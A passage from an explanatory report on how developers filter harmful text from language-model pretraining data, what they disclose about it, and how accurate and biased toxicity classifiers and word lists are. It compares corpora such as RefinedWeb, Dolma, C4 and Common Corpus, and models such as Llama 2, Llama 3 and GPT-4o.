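Lucie-7B is the clearest case of a developer using these labels as their makers had hoped. The OpenLLM-France community, founded by the software company LINAGORA, built the model to offset the dominance of English in training data. Its French, German, Spanish and Italian web text came from RedPajama-V2 and makes up 54 percent of the tokens in the published dataset, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025).

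The Lucie team dropped every page whose web address RedPajama-V2 tagged as being on the UT1 blocklist. They also applied C4's rules, which removed documents containing toxic words, along with the Gopher rules and limits on perplexity. For all of these filters, they used the values supplied with RedPajama-V2 instead of computing their own. Their English web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from the FineWeb corpus. Arnett and colleagues report that FineWeb's makers had already filtered that corpus using a blocklist of web addresses.

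The team seems to have been unusually wary of web text. They first planned to use only sources known to be clean, such as Wikipedia, but relaxed this rule when they found they needed the quantity and variety of the web. They say they filtered RedPajama-V2 to select "higher quality data", and they list the toxicity filters next to those for garbled or repetitive text, so they used the labels as one part of a general cleaning. Gouvert and colleagues don't give the share of documents that each filter removed. They also don't say which UT1 categories they dropped, which could matter a good deal because UT1 has lists for blogs as well as for pornography.

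### Filtering by web address alone

RefinedWeb is a web corpus of about five trillion tokens, 600 billion of them public, built to train the Falcon models of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Its makers, Penedo and colleagues, filtered adult content only by web address. They had classifiers and word lists available but decided not to use either to delete pages.

Both of their reasons concern pages that a filter removes by mistake. Classifiers that read a page's text tend to remove too much writing by minorities, and word lists like C4's tend to remove legal and medical pages. An address filter also takes little compute. Penedo and colleagues ran it first, before extracting any text, so they avoided processing pages they were going to discard.

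The team began with 4.6 million domains from UT1 and tested the list on the 832 million pages mentioned above, of which 6.04 million matched. They then checked by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches. Fewer than 100 domains were listed wrongly, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, but they were so large that they accounted for a significant portion of everything the list removed. The team took these domains off the list. Anyone who filters by a ready-made UT1 label without repeating this check may be discarding similar sites.

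The second part of the filter checks the words in a page's address against three lists drawn up by Penedo and colleagues. A few unmistakably pornographic terms get a page removed even when they appear inside a longer string or are broken up by punctuation, because some sites try to disguise them. Other terms count only as whole words. Milder ones, such as "webcam" and "escort", count only if at least two of them appear, so that a medical or legal page is not lost over one suspicious word. The team found candidate terms by looking through the data and at pages that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, had rated as extreme, but they did not use the classifier to remove pages directly.

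Filtering by domain blocklist removes pornography but leaves most other toxic text in place. About 4.5 million of the 4.6 million listed domains are adult sites, and only 390 are listed for hate, racism and similar content. The filter misses an insult in the comments under a news article because the news site isn't on the list. Penedo and colleagues scored samples with Perspective and found RefinedWeb about as toxic as The Pile.

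### A threshold set by the need for text

Soldaini and colleagues used classifiers to delete text from Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that trains its OLMo models on it. They trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for NSFW content, on a public set of comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They ran both on individual sentences from Common Crawl and removed each sentence that scored above a threshold. If a long page contains one abusive comment, this method removes the comment and keeps the rest of the page, whereas C4's rule would have removed the whole page if the comment contained a listed word.

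Most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1. With a threshold of 0.4, the filters removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text. With a threshold of 0.0004, which was meant to catch even slightly toxic sentences, they removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent. For each threshold, the team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on up to 150 billion tokens and tested it on eight benchmarks of abilities such as question answering and commonsense reasoning. The stricter filter generally produced the better model.

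They still chose the lenient one, because the strict one would have left them short of their minimum of two to three trillion tokens. This was because, much earlier, they had downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as they thought they would need, to save storage and computing. They had assumed that cleaning would shrink it at least tenfold, and were surprised that their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates removed largely different text, so the losses added up. For future versions, they planned to start with more of Common Crawl and filter more strictly.

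Stability AI had loosened its image filter because the strict setting made the model worse at drawing people. Dolma's strict setting made the model better on the tests that the team cared about, but the team still chose the looser one because it needed more text. This result doesn't show that removing toxic text improves a model. The two thresholds differ by about a quarter of the text, all of it sentences that scored between 0.0004 and 0.4, and the classifiers gave most of these little chance of being toxic. Removing them may have helped for some other reason, for instance if careless or garbled writing tends to score slightly above zero.

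For Reddit posts, which make up about 80 billion tokens of Dolma, the team could also use labels that people had applied. They removed posts that users had marked "over 18" when posting and posts that moderators had taken down. They also excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or NSFW, counting a forum as NSFW if more than 10 percent of its posts carried that tag. The remaining posts went through the same content filters as the web text, as did the C4 portion of Dolma, which Google had already put through a word filter years before. As a final check, the team trained and released OLMo-1B, a model based on the corpus. Anyone who trains on Dolma now gets the 0.4 threshold by default.

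### Old texts and scarce data

Dolma's makers could plan to download more of the web next time, but that isn't possible for a corpus of texts whose copyright has expired. Arnett and colleagues worked on Common Corpus, a large multilingual collection of public-domain texts, mostly books and periodicals, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Such text is much scarcer than web text, and a good deal of it expresses the prejudices of its time. The team argues that open models in particular need carefully prepared data, because users can easily undo the safeguards that developers add later.

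The available classifiers were a poor fit because developers train them on modern web comments, while much of this text comes from scanned pages and has recognition errors and an old-fashioned style. The classifier that Arnett and colleagues tried gave higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters or with words such as "fear" and "army" in harmless contexts. Filtering by such scores could have needlessly discarded a large part of a small supply of text.

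The team made its own labels instead, scoring each text from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm: bias by race or origin, bias by gender or sexuality, bias by religion, bias by disability, and violence and abuse. A text scores 0 if it mentions a stereotype objectively, 1 if it implies a biased belief, 2 if it states one openly but without aggression, and 3 if it promotes hatred or calls for violence. The team told annotators to disregard slurs as such, so that the scores would reflect what a text argues rather than its vocabulary.

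People scored only 15 passages, which the team used to choose a language model as annotator and to refine the annotation instructions. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, and Llama 3.1 agreed well with the human scores. Llama 3.1 then labelled two million samples from 13 collections in nine languages, and the team trained a smaller, faster classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of them. Across the collections, between 0 and 3 percent of texts got the highest score. Violence was the most common finding, partly because the language models flagged almost any description of a violent event. Fifteen passages provide limited evidence of how well the labelling works across nine languages and several centuries of writing.

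The team proposes a use for the labels that isn't found in the other corpora. Texts with low scores would stay in with a content warning. A language model would rewrite the worst texts in a "detoxified" form, and the new versions would go back into the corpus, so the developer would lose hardly any text. If the warning appears next to the text during training, the model also learns from the label, which is the basic idea of conditional pretraining. However, a newspaper article from 1850 that a model has rewritten is no longer good evidence of how people wrote in 1850.

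### The corpora by kind of use

The table sorts the corpora by what happened to the label. The last column gives the share of text flagged or removed, where the makers published one.

| Kind of use | Corpus | Label | Who acted on it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the user | OSCAR 22.01 | adult web addresses | up to each user | 0.06% of French documents flagged |
| Left to the user | RedPajama-V2 | obscene-word count; web-address category | up to each user; Lucie's developers did | – |
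| Probably only measured | The Pile | profanity checker | apparently nobody | – |
| Filter inherited for one part | RedPajama-V1 | C4's word list | C4's makers | – |
| Filter, whole pages | C4 | word list | its makers | – |
| Filter, whole pages | RefinedWeb | web addresses | its makers | 0.73% matched before corrections |
| Filter, whole pages | Lucie | RedPajama-V2's labels | the model's developers | – |
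| Filter, single sentences of web text | Dolma | hate and NSFW classifiers | its makers | 5.5–7.3% removed |
| Kept with a warning, or rewritten | Common Corpus (Toxic Commons) | five scores from 0 to 3 | proposed by the labels' makers | 0–3% with the top score |

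## How many language-model developers filter for harmful text, and can outsiders tell?

Anyone can download C4 or Dolma and see what its makers left in, but most companies that build leading language models keep their training data private, so outsiders depend on what the developers write about it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) is the broadest attempt to collect these descriptions. It surveys 55 technical reports on English language models for ways of removing harmful text before pretraining.

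### Fifty-five technical reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier drew their sample from six public leaderboards to include both small older models and recent chatbots. They took every system that beat the baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, or scored at least 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style test. They added the top 50 from the reading test SQuAD, the top 50 from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and all the models on two safety leaderboards. This gave 47 reports. They searched each one for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate", and followed the references to 13 more papers. That makes 60, but they report 55 and don't explain the difference. Five of the added papers describe a dataset or a sampling method, and leaving those out would give 55.

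They sorted what they found into eight kinds.

| Kind | What the developers do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | train only on trusted collections such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | pick web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | keep pages that resemble trusted text | GPT-3, GLaM |
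| Toxicity classifier | remove text that a model scores as toxic | Qwen, OLMo |
| Rule-based | remove text that matches a word list or similar rule | T5, Gemma |
| Web-address blocklist | remove pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | have people choose sources or label examples | BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | apply the company's own rules | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5 |

The first three kinds of filtering don't target harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tried two quality filters and found that both left most toxic sentences in place, so a report that mentions only quality filtering shouldn't count as a report of safety filtering. Their table covers 37 systems, usually only the latest release in each family. Of these, 14 appear only under the first three kinds and 13 appear under at least one of the other five. They found no mention of filtering for the remaining ten: Alpaca,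 Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova and Reka.

### Reading the silences

Several of those ten don't belong on a list of developers who may have skipped filtering. Alpaca and Zephyr are fine-tuned versions of other developers' base models, so their makers had no pretraining data to filter. Including GPT-4 is a mistake, at least under a broad definition of harm. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain "inappropriate erotic content", and had removed them before pretraining. An earlier survey, *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), records this filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier may have left it out because they define harm as damage to groups vulnerable to discrimination, though they do count C4's word list, whose most frequent matches are sexual terms.

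They also list DeepMind's Gopher only as a quality-filtered model, but Arnett and colleagues report that its developers used Google SafeSearch, which mainly screens out pornography. With these corrections, developers described some step against harmful content for 15 of 35 systems. This is a count of statements in reports about models that did well on English leaderboards. It can't be used to calculate the share of the industry that filters, since the seven developers who remain silent may have filtered too.

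When a developer says it filtered its data, the statement can be nearly as hard to interpret. The survey lists Google's Gemma as using both classifiers and rules to filter toxic text, based on a passage about "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". A developer whose classifier removed mostly garbled text could truthfully write the same thing. For Gemini, Google said in 2023 only that it removed harmful content according to its own policies.

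Stranisci and Hardmeier see a trend in this. Developers of the earliest models ignored harmful text, a second group filtered it and published their methods, and recent developers describe their filtering only in generic terms, with Dolma and RefinedWeb named as exceptions. The dates don't fit perfectly, because Stranisci and Hardmeier credit the second stage to a critical paper from 2021, but their example of it, C4, is older. They conclude that developers lost interest in filtering pretraining data and turned to post-training. The reports support the narrower conclusion that developers now write less about filtering.

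### Llama 2: measured and kept

Meta's Llama 2 is the clearest documented case of a developer measuring the toxicity of its training text and then deciding to keep that text. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) scored the English part of the pretraining data with a version of the language model HateBERT fine-tuned to recognise hateful statements about minorities. They scored each line separately, averaged the line scores for each document, and plotted the results for a random tenth of the corpus. About 0.2 percent of documents scored 0.5 or higher.

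This figure is low because it averages the scores of each page's lines. If one line of a 20-line page scores 0.95 and the other 19 score 0.02, the page scores about 0.07 and counts as clean. The figure gives the share of documents that are toxic for most of their length, and leaves out most pages with a single abusive comment. It also doesn't measure pornography, which the classifier was not built to find.

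Dolma's makers had kept text because they were running short of it. Meta can't have had that reason, since removing 0.2 percent of the documents would have cost only three or four billion of its two trillion tokens, if the flagged documents were of average length. Touvron and colleagues write that "no additional filtering was conducted on the datasets" beyond leaving out some sites with a lot of personal information, and they give three reasons:

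- Developers can use the model for more tasks. Their example is hate speech detection, which a model may do badly if it has seen little hate speech.
- Heavy filtering can accidentally remove much of what people write by or about some demographic groups.
- The chat version needed fewer examples during safety training. Touvron and colleagues present this as something they observed, and cite three earlier papers in support.

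Other researchers have since tested these reasons in controlled experiments. Even if the second reason is accepted as stated, it applies much more to a strict filter than to the one Meta's own measurement suggests, which would remove one document in 500. Such a filter could still affect some groups more than others, but it could hardly erase them from the data.

Meta also published results that count against the decision. Touvron and colleagues had each base model continue prompts from ToxiGen, a benchmark about minority groups, and measured the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic.

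| Model family | 7B | 13B | 30B to 40B | 65B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 23.00 | 23.08 | 22.57 | 21.77 |
| Llama 2 | 21.25 | 26.10 | 21.19 | 24.60 |
| Falcon | 14.53 | – | 23.44 | – |
| MPT | 22.32 | – | 22.61 | – |

Llama 2 did slightly better than its predecessor at two sizes and worse at the other two. Touvron and colleagues speculate that it failed to beat other models because they had not filtered its training data aggressively. We can't tell from the table whether they are right. The makers of Falcon's web data removed pornographic sites but didn't use a toxicity classifier to delete text. The two Falcon models have the same developers and filtering rules, yet their scores differ by nine points, so something other than the filter must explain most of that gap.

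Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their choice makes safety depend more on the later stages of training, and warn that developers should deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning. Meta released the base model as well as the chat version, so users could skip this tuning.

Careful readers misread even this unusually open account. Soldaini and colleagues, who tried to piece together how other developers had prepared their data, wrote that Meta had not explicitly discussed toxicity filtering for Llama 2 but appeared not to have done any. Their inference was right, but they overlooked Meta's statement that it had done "no additional filtering." That statement covers only Meta's own filtering. If Meta included C4 again, as it had for the first LLaMA model, part of the text had already gone through Google's word filter.

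### What Meta disclosed afterwards

A year later, Meta did filter for harmful text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing websites known for adult content and websites that ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards. Meta also counted "dirty words", a method from C4's makers, to catch adult sites missing from its lists, and applied similar filters to text in other languages. The paper's description of the data doesn't explain why Meta changed its mind or give the share of text removed.

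The change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is smaller than it looks. Llama 3's filters work mostly on whole websites, and the word count is meant to find pornography. Meta's classifiers for the text of individual pages measured quality or identified code and mathematics. Like RefinedWeb's makers, Meta may have removed most pornography but kept hateful comments from ordinary sites. Its first two reasons for leaving Llama 2's data unfiltered concerned such comments. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that Llama 3's developers detected toxic content without removing it, but that describes Llama 2.

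For Llama 4, Meta disclosed less. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored the company on a long list of transparency questions. Three of them cover how a developer processed its data, for what purpose, and with what techniques, and the examples of a good answer include removing toxic data. Meta got zero on all three, with the note "Not disclosed". It got the point for stating the amount of data, about 40 trillion tokens for one of the two models and 22 trillion for the other.

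Meta's current models belong to a new family called Muse. In an announcement about how it builds and tests them, Meta says that its protections start with filtering the data the model learns from, and a separate page about training data mentions "privacy and safety safeguards". Meta doesn't specify in either place what kind of content it removes. The section on chemical and biological risks in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, covers refusals, resistance to attacks and user monitoring, but Meta notes that it is not describing every measure.

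Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) justified holding back information on the grounds that publishing the full set of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse would weaken them. This argument is reasonable for systems that watch for malicious users, who could learn to avoid them, but much weaker for pretraining filters against pornography or hate speech. A user who learns that a company removed adult sites before training can't put them back into a model that runs on the company's servers.

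### Current practice at other developers

OpenAI has described its filtering in varying detail, and the differences may not reflect changes in the filtering itself. For GPT-4, the company named one target, erotic text. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says OpenAI used its Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, and other safety classifiers to filter out child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said that most of its effective safety work happened after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context, and described the data filters as an additional layer of defence.

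Two years later, in the only sentence on the subject in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says the data was "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information". Readers can't tell from that sentence whether OpenAI kept all of GPT-4o's filters, added to them or dropped some. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of the pretraining data, but doesn't say what it changed.

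Anthropic also says little about how it filters training data. Its long system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model from June 2026, includes detailed results on refusals and misuse. For the training data, Anthropic mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a toxicity classifier, a detector of weapons-related text or a model that recognises badly written pages. The newsletter report *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Soldaini and colleagues knew "next to nothing" about the pretraining data for the first Claude models.

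The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the most specific account of filtering by a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It describes blocking about 13 million web domains and 36,289 words, then running one classifier for pornography and another for toxicity. Contrary to Meta's reasoning, the InternLM2 team expected toxic and pornographic text to hurt the model's performance as well as make its output less safe. *Large Language Model Safety* describes Alibaba's method for Qwen as combining scores from models with human review. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harm filtering for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024).

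The InternLM2 and Llama 3 accounts also suggest that web-address lists are more common than the survey's table implies, since it shows only Falcon using them. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) counts such lists, keyword matching and fixed rules among the most widely used ways to remove undesirable text before training.

Developers often use "safety" for three targets: sexual content, toxic or hateful text, and technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A filter for one removes little of the others. The table lists them separately, with a dash where the developer's description doesn't mention such a filter.

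| Model | Sexual content | Toxic or hateful text | Dangerous technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | erotic text removed | – | – |
| Llama 2 (2023) | no filter | measured and kept | no filter |
| Llama 3 (2024) | adult sites removed | only sites ranked as harmful removed | – |
| InternLM2 (2024) | lists and a classifier | lists and a classifier | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | child abuse material removed | hateful content removed | weapons-related content removed |
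| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | unspecified "classification" | unspecified "classification" | unspecified "classification" |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | unspecified filtering | unspecified filtering | unspecified filtering |

Developers have filtered out pornography for longer than other kinds of harmful text, probably because lists of adult sites are easy to get and few developers want their chatbot to produce erotica unprompted. Only OpenAI said its filters targeted dangerous technical knowledge, and it said so for GPT-4o.

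### Scores and disclosure rules

Developers have also disclosed less about subjects other than filtering. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) gave the companies it assessed an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was one of the subjects on which they disclosed least. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added questions about data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Developers of open models scored above average, as did companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The largest American companies ranked in the middle, and Wan suggests that they want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

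The EU's AI Act also requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training content, using a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared the day before the model went on the European market. It confirms that the company used more than ten trillion tokens of text, some of it from Common Crawl, and applied "safety filtering" to public datasets before training. The data section of the model's system card leaves out these details.

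The form's section on removing content covers only content that is illegal under EU law, which excludes legal pornography, most insults and much dangerous technical information. In a two-sentence answer, OpenAI says it takes measures to avoid or remove illegal material, and that these "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known illegal ones. It doesn't say that it used any of these methods on this model. OpenAI wrote only "N/A" in the final optional section, where it could have described other filters.

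OpenAI gives more detail about its copyright filtering. It says it consulted the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for counterfeiting and piracy when excluding sites that repeatedly infringe copyright. For harmful content, it names no list, category or threshold, and doesn't say how much text it removed.

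## Are the labels accurate enough to delete data by?

Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's training data partly because it expected a filter to remove a lot of harmless text too. How much harmless text a filter removes depends on its classifier's error rates and on how rare harmful text is. Suppose 1 percent of a developer's billion documents, or 10 million, are harmful, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It flags 9 million harmful documents and 19.8 million harmless ones, so only about 31 percent of the documents it flags are harmful. It also misses 1 million harmful documents.

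These error rates are close to those of a real product. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that detects harmful messages, reports that the service caught 88.6 percent of harmful English texts and wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of harmless ones. If one message in a hundred were harmful, about 41 percent of the service's flags would be correct.

The filter in the example is still useful despite such figures. If the developer deletes everything it flags, the harmful share of the corpus falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and 2 percent of the harmless text is lost. A developer with text to spare can accept that loss.

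The table adds two invented settings to the example, to show how the balance shifts with the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmful share of removals | Harmful documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 million (60%) | 2 million (0.2%) | 75% | 4 million |
| Middle | 9 million (90%) | 19.8 million (2%) | 31% | 1 million |
| Low | 9.8 million (98%) | 148.5 million (15%) | 6% | 0.2 million |

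Lowering the threshold from high to middle deletes about six harmless documents for each additional harmful one, and lowering it from middle to low deletes about 160.

An average error rate can also hide heavy losses for a small group. Suppose 1 percent of the harmless documents are in a dialect that the classifier often misclassifies, and it flags 40 percent of them. If it flags 1.6 percent of the other harmless documents, its overall false alarm rate is still about 2 percent. Most research on mistaken removals has been about losses of this kind.

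### What the early filters removed

The best-known evidence concerns C4's word list, which was originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 percent, but these held 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a single listed word is enough to reject a page and a long page has more chances to contain one.

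The team sorted a random 100,000 of the pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Among 22 kinds of identity term, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. The team read a sample of removed pages and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of the removals met the list's own standard but many did not. Several of the wrongly removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

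Later papers most often quote the figures on dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets, to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The word list had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The team didn't measure how many of the removed pages in each dialect were offensive, and a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages. But the nearly sevenfold gap between African American and White-aligned English is too wide to attribute to those weaknesses without further evidence.

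The 42 percent amounts to few pages. Of the pages left in C4, 0.07 percent, or roughly 255,000, are in African American English, which implies that the list removed about 185,000. Those are well under 1 percent of all the pages it removed. Keeping them all would hardly have made C4 dirtier, and it would have saved almost half of the corpus's small stock of the dialect.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web data at all. The paper on the multilingual model *BLOOM* (2022) cites their audit among its reasons for distrusting automatic filtering, and the RefinedWeb paper gives similar reasons for filtering by web address.

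A toxicity classifier can learn the same bias from its training examples. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) traced this bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They made the finished model less toxic in four ways, such as training it further on non-toxic comments or steering its output with a classifier, rather than filtering its pretraining data. They then measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

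Stronger treatment widened the gap between dialects. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, the ratio was almost 400. A model like that is nearly useless for people who write in African American English, although few developers would use such a strong setting.

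Xu and colleagues blame the labels. All four methods relied on Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites that crowd workers rated for toxicity. Raters who don't know African American English tend to misread it as rude. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words for those minorities appear unusually often in the toxic examples, and a classifier learns to treat the words as a sign of toxicity. Both explanations apply equally to a classifier that deletes training data.

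### Filtering C4 by toxicity score

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind ran the experiment on pretraining data. They scored C4 with Perspective, removed every document above a threshold, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest, repeating this for three thresholds. For each model, the table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scores above 0.5 for toxicity. It also gives the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, on documents with low and high toxicity scores.

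| Threshold | C4 documents kept | Chance of a toxic continuation | Loss, documents below 0.1 | Loss, documents at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Perspective scored only 0.6 percent of C4's documents at 0.5 or more, meaning more likely toxic than not. Even the mildest of the three filters removed about 25 documents for every one of these. That filter also brought the largest gain, cutting toxic continuations by 16 points while removing 15 percent of the text. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 35 percent of the text and cut toxic continuations by only 3 more points, the same poor trade-off as in the invented example.

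Filtering worsened the model's predictions most for text about and by minorities. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering it did worse on the sentences about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English, which the unfiltered model already found harder to predict, than on tweets in White-aligned English.

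Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate what the models wrote. Once a model had become much less toxic, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. When real harms are rare, false positives make up a larger share of what a classifier flags. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". Perspective also gave that model higher toxicity scores when it continued tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English, but the raters saw no such difference.

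These studies are five years old and cover a word list, the version of Perspective available then, and models that are tiny by today's standards. Welbl and colleagues thought the loss to minorities might be avoidable with less biased classifiers.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

Besides surveying technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven common filters on five samples from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified the people named in the documents and matched the names to Wikidata, a public database. This let them sort an average of 128,000 mentions per sample by gender and by origin, "Western" or "post-colonial". They then counted how many mentions each filter would remove.

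| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
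| Quality: resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality: resembles pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 percent of the mentions in every group, while the quality filters removed between 11 and 45 percent. The word lists fell in between, and C4's list removed several times as much as any of the classifiers. A developer who skips toxicity filtering for fear of excluding these groups, but applies a quality filter of this kind without the same concern, takes a greater risk of excluding them.

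Stranisci and Hardmeier stress that the harm filters affect women most. The gap is clear for Dolma's classifier and profanity-check, which both removed Western women about three or four times as often as Western men. For Perspective, it amounts to about four mentions in a sample of 22,000. Part of the gap also comes from the filters removing what their makers meant them to remove. The occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women was "pornographic actor", which was not among the common occupations of Western women in the unfiltered samples. A developer who wants pornography out of the data will inevitably remove more women than men.

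The test covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry. It can't detect the loss of a dialect or of ordinary people's writing about their own lives, which the 2021 studies were about.

The classifiers also disagreed about what is toxic. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's did. Perspective flagged 459, most of which the other two had also flagged. Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may therefore have removed largely different sentences.

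### Text about a harm and text that does harm

Filters also remove many pages by mistake for reasons unrelated to dialect or identity. A page on suicide prevention shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages suicide, and a classifier with only two labels, safe and toxic, must give the prevention page one or the other. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) uses three labels instead. "Safe" pages are unrelated to any harm. "Topical" pages discuss a harm, such as an encyclopaedia article on the history of riots or a company's explanation of ethical hacking. "Toxic" pages promote the harm or help people commit it, such as a guide to buying drugs on hidden websites. The labels cover five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm.

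They wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it label a million pages from each of three sources.

| Source | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

C4 has about three pages that discuss a harm for every page that does harm. A filter that couldn't distinguish them would delete 9 percent of the corpus, three quarters of it by mistake. The share of pages that discuss a harm is higher in the two cleaned corpora because their quality rules discard shopping pages and leave proportionally more news, health and law. This makes the labeller's job harder. Half a percent of C4's pages were still toxic for sexual content, compared with 2.2 percent of Common Crawl, which suggests how much C4's word list missed.

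Mendu and colleagues checked the labels against 491 pages that two experts had judged. GPT-4o found 79 percent of the toxic pages, and 87 percent of the pages it labeled toxic were toxic (its precision). Perspective had a precision of 80 percent but found only 51 percent of the toxic pages, largely because it is weak on misinformation, drugs and self-harm. The test set has a much higher share of toxic pages than the web does, so precision on ordinary pages could be much lower.

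The averages combine very different results for different types of harm. For sexual content, GPT-4o reached 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall. For hate and violence, it reached 73 percent precision and 61 percent recall. Many of the errors came from pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. The team also trained a small model, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels to process large corpora cheaply. Its results for hate and violence were weaker still, with 59 percent precision and 44 percent recall against GPT-4o's own labels. A developer who used HarmFormer to decide which pages to delete would remove a lot of journalism about hate crimes and miss more than half of the pages that GPT-4o labeled as hateful or violent.

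The instructions did not work as well with other models either. Given the same wording, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55 percent of the toxic pages, Gemma 2 found 23 percent, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3 percent.

### Language models as labellers

Language models are the obvious replacement for Perspective once it closes, because they can follow written definitions and use context far better than a word list does. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven models on Civil Comments, the dataset Xu and colleagues used, and found a new kind of error.

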